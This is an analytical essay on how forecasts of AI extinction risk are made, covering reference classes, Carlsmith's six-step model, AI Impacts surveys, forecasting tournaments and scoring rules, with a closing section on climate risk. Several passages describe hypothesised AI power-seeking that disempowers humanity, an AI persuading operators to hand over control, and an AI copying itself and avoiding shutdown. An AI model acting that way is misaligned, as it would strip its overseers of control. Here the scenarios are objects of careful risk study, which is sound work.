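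Across all the classes, his weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75% and his geometric mean is 0.03%. Depending on how he interprets and combines the classes, his prior for extinction caused by AI by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The raw entries range more widely, from zero to 67%.

The species class and the known-risks class give rival estimates of the same risk from AI, like two experts who disagree, whereas asteroids and pandemics are separate risks within one class. The geometric mean of odds is therefore a reasonable alternative to the arithmetic mean when averaging across classes. With just these two classes, weighted equally, the arithmetic mean is 3.3% and the geometric mean of odds gives 0.2%, which is lower by a factor of about 17.

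The species figures describe the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears. A forecast for a fixed date such as 2070 therefore has to account for when superhuman AI might appear and whether it will appear at all. If it appeared in 2050, only twenty of those fifty years would fall before 2070, and if it never appeared, there would be no such risk.

Freitas-Groff separately estimated how far AI might take control of resources that people could otherwise use. These estimates range from 5% to 60%, and he expects the chance of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to lie between them and his estimates for extinction. However, many of the control estimates are shares rather than probabilities. For example, humans use about half of the world's land, but this does not mean that a newly capable species has a 50% chance of taking everything. Similarly, an AI might run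 half of the economy with people still in charge.

### Whether AI has a reference class at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the attempt to find a reference class for AI extinction risk fails. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a reference class is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced the past cases and the one that will produce the new case. Coin tosses are the most similar, because the next toss works just like the last. Car accidents are a little less similar, and political events such as a country leaving the euro are less similar still. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is far less similar to past cases than any of these.

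They consider animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as possible classes, and reject all three. They think the main uncertainties are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and that we can't learn anything about either from these classes.

Narayanan and Kapoor use asteroids as their example of an extinction risk that researchers can estimate. Researchers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests and a few physical assumptions to calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns concern technical progress and government. Some forecasters have tried to supply a theory by assuming that human-level AI will need about as much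 computation as the human brain, but this is much less certain than the physics of dust. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also affects the species class, since Freitas-Groff's adjustment for speed relies on estimates of the same kind.

Critics of the species reference class are right that the extinction of the mammoths doesn't help predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI. But a forecaster can estimate that separately and use the species class only for what happens afterwards. Their point about control is harder to answer. People design AI systems, train them and test them before release, while mammoths had no such control over humans. The record therefore contains no case in which a weaker species controlled a stronger one and then lost that control.

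Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". If similarity comes in degrees, a poor class might still provide a little information. Freitas-Groff argues that even his wide range counts against some views, because a forecaster can start from a probability of extinction well above a half only by relying almost entirely on megafauna and on humans as the sole newcomer. He also thinks the range shows that the danger is too large to dismiss as a remote possibility that matters only because the stakes are enormous.

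The upper limit seems more reliable than the lower one, which depends on which species he averaged over. If he had averaged over every mammal species instead of every primate, the 50% for megafauna would have fallen below 1 in 10,000. There is a good reason to use a narrower group, since hardly anyone would count shrews as a highly intelligent species. But that reason depends on a judgement about what AI will be like, and critics who expect AI to remain a tool would reject the primates as well.

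Without a reference class, a low probability has no statistical support either. One reader of the essay objected that uncertainty allows for a high risk as well as a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, but that is a position about policy and does not make extinction less likely.

### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky makes a different complaint in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, where he describes how three people could put self-improving AI into three classes. One writer placed it among beliefs that a new world is coming, which supposedly have never come true. The economist Robin Hanson placed it among sudden increases in the rate of growth, of which he counted four: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years, and the number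 of farmers every 860 years. The modern economy doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extended the series and expected the next doubling time to be one or two weeks.

Yudkowsky would put AI in the class of deep changes in how complex things come about, alongside the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Judging by that class, people who expect the future to resemble the past will look far too cautious. He calls the exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis", because each side can always answer the other's class with a new one. Afterwards, whoever turned out to be right could say that AI had obviously belonged in their class.

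A conversation-halter, in his terms, is an argument that tells people to stop looking for further arguments. Sometimes stopping is sensible. In one experiment, people who planned in detail where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while those who were simply asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the detailed plans made the forecasts worse, and the best forecast would have been the date they had finished the year before.

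Yudkowsky accepts using last year's shopping to predict this year's because the past cases resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. He sees no such close resemblance between the invention of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI, so he thinks experiments on shoppers cannot show that it is wise to ignore detailed arguments about AI. He prefers to reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions will be weak and vague.

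Hanson answered that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent much time on Yudkowsky's arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually did not try to end it. Hanson also thinks the inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that the important question is how well grounded a forecaster's concepts are. Someone who reasons about causes with untested concepts such as "self-improving" may do no better than someone who uses a loose reference class. Another sceptic asked whether weak causal predictions had ever beaten chance, and Hanson replied that only a systematic collection of past predictions could show whether they had.

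Yudkowsky and Hanson had already disagreed about this years earlier, when Yudkowsky claimed that no past situation was similar enough to AI to permit an outside view. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) replied that useful comparisons do not need such close matches. He proposed a class of all cases in which somebody predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. One could then count how often the predicted events occurred. Yudkowsky objected in the same thread that if a class is not immediately obvious, you cannot make one up and call it an outside view.

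Hanson's class is ingenious and would be worth collecting, but it would mix predictions by physicists with predictions by prophets. Anyone who used it for AI would have to decide which group AI researchers resemble.

People now use "outside view" to mean much more than reference classes. One AI forecaster, who had once urged others to use the outside view more, later proposed that they drop the term. He had heard people apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The research on forecasting supports reference classes, but using the same term for the other methods gives them undeserved prestige. He still values many of these methods, but wants people to name the one they are using.

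*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows how broad the term "outside view" has become. Its computer model combines a step-by-step account of how AI could cause a catastrophe with several "outside view" arguments, including surveys of experts and the argument that humanity could lose its place as the most powerful species. Users rate how strongly these arguments support a catastrophe on a scale from 0 to 1, then choose how much weight to give the ratings, without counting any cases. The model usefully makes these judgements visible, but a rating of 0.2 is an opinion about an analogy and does not mean, as a base rate of 0.2 would, that something happened in a fifth of cases.

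Some people objected to banning the term "the outside view" and suggested saying "an outside view" instead. Even this small change would help, because it reminds the listener that there are other outside views.

Freitas-Groff agrees with Yudkowsky that a reference class should start a conversation, not end it. He is less troubled by "reference class tennis", in which each side argues from its own preferred class, because some classes are more plausible than others and comparing them at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low probability.

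### Choosing a class by its causes

If a forecaster applied Yudkowsky's barrel test strictly, none of the classes for AI would pass. A rat and a human are much more like each other than either is like a computer program. A more lenient test is whether the past outcomes had the same cause that people expect in the case of AI.

The researcher who counted mass deaths worked out the base rate, then looked for features that the worst catastrophes and extinctions had in common. Some causes, such as changes in climate, were large from the start. Others spread by copying themselves, as diseases do, or by coordinating, as armies do. AI systems can be copied, can adapt to new information, and may learn to coordinate. From the historical record, he put the chance of an event that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years at 5%. Because of AI's features, he expected it to add about 10 percentage points,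 though this figure is his own judgement.

The species class is also more informative when we look at causes than when we use its average alone. Humans wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff compares this to the worry that AI might improve too abruptly for people to adapt. The comparison is suggestive, although climate change also contributed to the losses and may have affected the continents differently. In the data he uses on invasive mammals, each mammal predator that people introduced to an island raised the chance that a given bird species would die out by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced herbivores had no effect. A newcomer's effect therefore depends on whether it has a use for the existing species or for the resources they need.

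This test cannot settle which class to use when people disagree about the causes. Someone who thinks AI will pursue aims of its own will choose the species class, and someone who thinks it will malfunction like other machines will choose product defects. Each needs an inside view of AI to pick a class, which the outside view was supposed to avoid. Forecasters can still guard against choosing a class to get the number they want by writing down the class, and their reason for choosing it, before working out the number.

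### A goal-directed threat among accidental ones

The most important dispute of this kind concerns the list of known extinction risks. Freitas-Groff thinks the list may understate the danger from AI, mainly because a risk such as an asteroid has no aims and does not look for survivors or change course when people defend themselves.

Some entries on his list involve people who intend to kill. Once the per-century figures are corrected, the mean for bioterrorism, biological warfare and nuclear war is 0.024% over fifty years. The mean for the other 13 entries is about 0.001%, 24 times lower. This seems to support him, but most of the difference comes from the bioterrorism estimate, which rests on a very long extrapolation. Without that estimate, the ratio is about 8. Human attackers also differ from the AI that people fear, because few of them want everyone dead and they have only human abilities.

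Having goals can also make a threat easier to manage. People can try to train an AI to be harmless, negotiate with it or test it in advance, none of which is possible with an asteroid. A forecaster who removes AI from the list because it has goals should therefore not assume that every difference from the other risks makes it more dangerous.

The known risks give a prior of 0.0054% and the species class gives 6.7%, so the choice between them changes the odds of extinction by a factor of about 1,300. Anyone who switches from the first class to the second because AI has goals is in effect claiming that having goals multiplies the odds by that much. They may be right, but few people would have named so large a factor if asked for it directly. They would also be counting AI's goals twice if, after switching, they treated them as evidence when updating.

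A forecaster who is unsure whether AI will have such goals can use both classes. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI will pursue aims that conflict with people's and be capable enough to act on them. If she uses the species class in that case and the known risks otherwise, her prior is 30% of 6.7% plus 70% of 0.0054%, or about 2%. The known risks contribute almost nothing, so the result depends almost entirely on the 30% and the 6.7%.

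But the 6.7% is partly an average over apes that never harmed another species, and Freitas-Groff included them because an intelligent newcomer may turn out to be harmless. Her 30% already allows for that. If she assumes that the AI is capable and in conflict with people, humans are the closer comparison, and the megafauna figure of 50% would give her a prior of 30% × 50%, or 15%. Dividing by eight great apes as well would lower it to about 2%, but that would count the chance that the AI is harmless twice.

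## How estimates of AI risk are made and tested

Hardly any of the figures people quote for existential risk from AI come from reference classes. A few writers have split the danger into steps and multiplied the steps' probabilities. Some numbers, such as Ord's 1 in 10, are one person's overall judgement. The rest come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, and websites where volunteers post predictions.

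### Multiplying the steps of an argument

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI. Carlsmith considered one scenario, in which people build AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He divided it into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
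|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
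| This goes on to disempower almost all of humanity permanently | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to 5%. In 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Modest changes to the steps can produce a revision of that size, since raising the two 40% steps to 56% would roughly double the total.

Breaking the argument into steps shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't make them agree. When reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities for the same steps, the philosopher David Thorstad arrived at an overall probability of 0.00002%, and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares arrived at more than 77%.

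The method is also easy to misuse. Anyone who wants a low total can add steps, because even ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%. People also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate a later one. Carlsmith's fifth step, permanent disempowerment, assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power. A forecaster who gave it 10% because it looks far-fetched today would cut Carlsmith's total to a quarter of its value. His total also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to design a pathogen, so it is too narrow to be an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

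### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has run the four most widely quoted surveys. Katja Grace led all of them, and each went to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Grace wrote AI Impacts' *FAQ* to correct what she sees as misunderstandings that make people underrate the surveys.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Median for an extinction-type outcome |
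|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 10% |

The first row measures something slightly different from the others. The 2016 survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. From 2022, AI Impacts also asked some respondents directly for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question has no deadline and does not assume that machines will ever be that capable. It covers most kinds of existential catastrophe, so its answers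 should be higher than estimates of extinction alone.

In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the direct question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large estimates.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the same question. These figures replace the 5% and 16.2% from 2023. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

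People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. The doubling of the median in a year therefore doesn't mean that researchers became twice as worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In December 2024 the share was 51% for the direct question and its two variants combined. The mean estimate rose by only about two percentage points.

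Nine in ten invitations went unanswered, so the people who replied may also differ from the field as a whole. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tried to estimate the size of this effect in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If researchers who give at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similar are three times as likely to reply as those who don't, they could make up 40% of the replies but only about 20% of the field. The same assumption would reduce the 51% in the latest survey to about 26%. The median would then fall below 10%, but a quarter of the field would still take the danger very seriously.

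Nobody knows whether the true bias is that large, or even its direction. Portfolio reports that the survey probably includes too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts looked for people to survey.

Surveys of self-selected groups show how much selection can affect estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on a similar question before hearing any of the speakers. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in existential-risk work gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. We can't infer much from either group about AI researchers in general. The Harvard question also asked about AI development that continued "unimpeded", which would tend to raise the estimates.

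*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their typical answer matches the median from December 2024, but this is hardly independent support, because language models learn from human writing, which includes a great deal about these surveys and the arguments behind them.

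### How wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts gave some researchers a narrower version of the extinction question, about catastrophe caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". Every such catastrophe would also count under the general question, so the narrower version can't have a higher probability. Yet the median answer was 10% for the narrower version and 5% for the general one. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves. The narrower version probably drew higher estimates because naming a cause brought a story to mind, as it did for the mechanics in the fault-tree experiment.

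Forecasts of when AI will arrive have the same weakness. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that two descriptions of human-level AI in the 2023 survey produced median dates more than 69 years apart. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference.

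The answer format may matter even more. People who answer in percentages will probably write 1% or 5% for an unlikely event, because hardly anyone thinks of writing 0.0001%. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict long-range risks, tested this with members of the public. Those who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction from AI this century at a few per cent. Others first saw the chances of some very unlikely events, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median estimate was below 1 in 10 million, more than 100,000 times lower.

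The test shows that most respondents had no settled probability to report. It does not show how much the odds format and the reminders of rare events each contributed, because it introduced both together. It also does not show which answer is better, since a percentage format may push people's answers up and a list of lightning strikes and plane crashes may push them down. AI researchers are presumably harder to sway, since many have thought about the question before, but a survey that takes them a few minutes gives them little chance to work out a number.

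This problem especially affects comparisons of AI with other existential risks. A respondent who has just read that asteroids pose a 1 in a million risk has received the same kind of reminder as the second group. If an interviewer shows the list first, the comparison will partly determine the estimate it was meant to put in context.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raises the broader objection that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea. Portfolio mentions a separate survey that put an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers, and only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median estimate of 10%, because a person can give an outcome a 1 in 10 chance and still worry more about something they expect next year. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of researchers found the spread of false information, such as deepfakes,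 a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% felt that way about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Surveys collect first impressions, so the Forecasting Research Institute designed a slower exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together superforecasters, who were selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, and specialists in existential risks. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, whereas the tournament's report gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

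Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage, each mixed team considered another team's arguments. Participants answered dozens of questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some about the next few years and others about 2050 or 2100. Extinction meant a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

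The tournament offered cash prizes for accuracy and for persuading others, but the institute could not wait until 2100 to award them. For the distant questions, it therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. If everyone works hard at a question and has no better clue to what others will say, the best way to predict their answers is to estimate the truth. Researchers had tested this method on the effects of Covid-19 policies and found that it worked as well as ordinary scoring. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that effort brings people closer to the truth only if there is evidence to find. If the tournament were repeated, participants could also predict one another by starting from the medians already published.

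For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the results were as follows.

| Group | Lowest quarter at or below | Median | Highest quarter at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', but at least a quarter of the experts gave a lower figure than the typical superforecaster. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the median was 12% among the experts and 2.1% among the superforecasters.

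Despite the gap, the two groups roughly agreed about how AI compares with nuclear war. Superforecasters put the probability of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074%, and nuclear experts put it at 0.55%. In both cases, the figure for AI was about five times as high. The expert comparison is weaker evidence of agreement, because one set of specialists estimated the risk from AI and another estimated the risk from nuclear war. Still, the similar ratios fit the possibility that people can rank risks without knowing how large any of them is.

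The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the groups closer to agreement. *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander's account of the results on Astral Codex Ten, reports that this did not happen for most of the risks. Even the most active participants seldom changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others.

The participants' written reasons help to explain this. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* found few quantitative models in them, particularly of what would happen after someone built powerful AI. Some participants thought an AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control. Others imagined it cooling the planet to make computers run faster and killing everyone by accident. A more hopeful suggestion was that it would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. The two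 sides probably had no way to settle such questions in four months.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group of 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%. The organisers asked both sides to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The best near-term crux was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

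More of the disagreement came from general views of how the world works. Sceptics expected change to be slow and people to adapt as problems appeared, while the concerned group thought a much more capable kind of agent might not leave time for that. When the question covered the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a severe fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. Much of the original gap was therefore about how soon the danger would come and how severe a disaster had to be to count, so a sceptic who gives 0.12% for this century may not think that advanced AI is safe.

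### Newer forecasts

Since the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which it regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked about catastrophes directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of people die within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

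| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get an overall probability from such figures, a forecaster has to estimate how likely each scenario is. If these were the only two scenarios and the rapid one had a 25% chance, the probability by 2100 would be 25% of 10% plus 75% of 2%, or 4%. Someone who quotes the 10% without the condition is assuming that AI will match the best humans within four years.

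The panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause. With rapid progress, the experts' median estimate was 15% by 2100, and the typical expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Whether the experts expect AI to be the main danger of the century or one of several therefore depends on what happens in the next few years. Some added that AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. People who compile lists of risks face the same problem, because they can count one risk under two headings.

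These are the most recent comparable forecasts of the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and they suit a current comparison better than the tournament's 12% and 2.1%. They do not replace its 3% and 0.38%, which are forecasts of extinction. Those date from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, but they are still the only tournament figures for extinction alone, so anyone who uses them should give the date.

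Forecasts can look far more alarming when the threshold for catastrophe is low. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes", including losses of over $100 billion, between 2025 and 2030. The institute's panel used a similar threshold in one question, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%.

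All these forecasts include what the forecaster expects people to do about the danger. The median expert and superforecaster on the panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A low estimate may therefore rest partly on an expectation of regulation, so it doesn't prove that regulation is unnecessary. One reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* pointed out that asteroids are simpler, because astronomers can estimate the risk as if nobody would try to deflect one. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their products more controllable as part of making them useful.

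Prediction platforms provide another kind of evidence. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and be scored on them, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance that machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. But Metaculus defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% forecast and thought it meant little for policy. Platforms are even less suited to forecasting extinction, because a score would matter only if people survived. A forecaster who cared only about their score would therefore give extinction the lowest probability allowed.

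### Whether track records can decide

If superforecasters have the better record, perhaps we should prefer their 0.38% to the specialists' 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor lean this way, insofar as they give any of the numbers weight. They cite research in which trained forecasters did better than subject specialists.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to suspect bias among the specialists. People often go into AI because they believe it will change the world, and then spend their careers among others who agree. Among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect some bias among forecasters too, since many have links to effective altruism, a movement that prioritizes AI risk. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may be why the experts' estimates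 were higher, although people who already found the arguments about AI risk convincing would also be more likely to attend.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* directly compares superforecasters and experts on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions, all resolved by mid-2025. It finds that the two groups did about equally well overall, which removes the simplest argument for preferring the superforecasters.

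Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI would achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%. AI systems did it in July 2025. Anyone whose estimate of 0.38% relied on slow progress should therefore raise it.

It is less clear how far to raise the superforecasters' estimate. The 2026 panel of experts thought that rapid progress would make an AI catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely as slow progress would. Multiplying 0.38% by five gives 1.9%, still below the AI experts' median. Even that increase is probably too large, because the superforecasters had presumably already allowed for some chance of rapid progress. Someone can also correctly predict when AI will win mathematics medals but misjudge the risk that it will kill people. The institute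 found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of long-range risk.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that scores cannot help. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%, which is ten thousand times too high.

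F is clearly better, but their scores would barely differ. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Let ε be G's minimum probability, 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability below ε, which make up a fraction ε of all events. On those events, F's score is better by about ε/4 on average. F's average advantage over all events is therefore ε²/4, or 0.000025.

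Luck has a much larger effect. The variance of a single score is about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This shrinks to the size of F's advantage only when N is about 160 million, so we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to be confident that F would come out ahead. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, is even less sensitive. With it, F's average advantage is ε³/3, and we would need about a trillion forecasts from each.

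Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who underestimates a risk by saying 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, and no later forecasts can make up for it. The rule rewards people who are unsure for reporting their average estimate, though Narayanan and Kapoor infer that they should report the upper end of their range. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should say about 1%, which is far above the lower figure but only half the higher one.

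Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that overestimates of rare events are undetectable, although the argument is right about ordinary track records, in which people have answered different questions and few of the events were very unlikely. If F and G forecast the same events, most of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. By a similar calculation, telling them apart then takes about 100,000 forecasts, or only about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%. Large errors can be detected with even fewer forecasts. If G gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events, almost certainly none will happen, whereas if each event really had a 1% chance, there would be only a 5% chance that none happened.

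Researchers could therefore learn much about who overestimates the probability of rare events by asking many people the same few hundred questions about such events. They would still have to assume that skill at predicting events such as bank failures or dam collapses carries over to AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2026 repost of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say estimates of existential risk from AI are no more rigorous than they were in 2024. They don't extend this criticism to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

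Directly testing the experts' 3% against the superforecasters' 0.38% would take about a hundred independent civilisations in humanity's position. The chance that all hundred survived AI until 2100 would be 5% if the experts were right and 68% if the superforecasters were right. We have only one civilisation, and its survival to 2100 would be just 1.03 times as likely under the superforecasters' estimate as under the experts'.

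## How estimates of existential risk from climate change are made

Climate scientists publish probabilities for how much the Earth will warm, but not for whether warming will cause human extinction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, can check its warming projections against physical theory, temperature records since the 19th century and evidence of climates from millions of years ago. It has no similar evidence for extinction, because no global civilisation has lived through several degrees of warming.

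Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe from climate change requires forecasting how much greenhouse gas people will emit, how strongly the climate will respond, how much damage a given amount of warming will do, and how well people will cope. Emissions and the climate's response determine the temperature, and researchers have studied both extensively. Estimates of the damage at very high temperatures, and of how societies in serious trouble would behave, rest mostly on judgement.

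### From emissions to warming

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' policies with their climate targets every year. Its October 2026 report, as reported in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), projects that warming could reach 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The world has already warmed by roughly 1.4°C, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*.

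UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) lowered the figure for current policies to 2.8°C, from 3.1°C in the 2024 edition, and the 2026 edition did not change it. The figure for pledges rose from 2.3–2.5°C to 2.6°C in the past year. Daily Sabah attributes the rise to the United States leaving the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions.

UNEP also calculates that five years of carbon dioxide emissions at the current rate, about 200 billion tonnes, add around 0.1°C to peak warming. If emissions stayed level until 2100, they would add about 1.5°C to the existing 1.4°C, for a total of about 2.9°C, which is close to the official projection. Reaching 6°C at that pace would take about 230 years. Much more warming this century would therefore require either far higher emissions or a climate that responds much more strongly than scientists expect.

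Forecasters now worry less about very high emissions. John Halstead, who wrote a book-length review of climate change as research for William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), recalled that current policies had once seemed likely to bring 4°C of warming, with more than a 10% chance of 6°C. By 2022 he expected about 2.7°C, with a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. UNEP's latest central figure is close to his, but that isn't evidence for his probabilities of 4°C and 6°C.

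The climate's response to carbon dioxide is usually summarised as climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of the gas in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3°C, with at least a 66% chance that the true value lies between 2.5°C and 4°C. Previously, as *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* notes, the estimated range had been 1.5–4.5°C since about the 1970s. Two doublings from the pre-industrial level of 278 parts per million would cause about 6°C of warming if the sensitivity is 3°C, and 9°C if it is 4.5°C.

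*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) puts the chance of a climate sensitivity above 4.5°C at 18%. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's range of 2.5–4°C. If at most 34% of the probability lies outside that range, split evenly between the two sides, at most 17% is left for everything above 4°C. BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism* describes an assessment whose upper bound was 3.9°C, or 4.5°C under other assumptions, and the 18% fits the higher bound better. There is still a small chance that sensitivity is well above both bounds.

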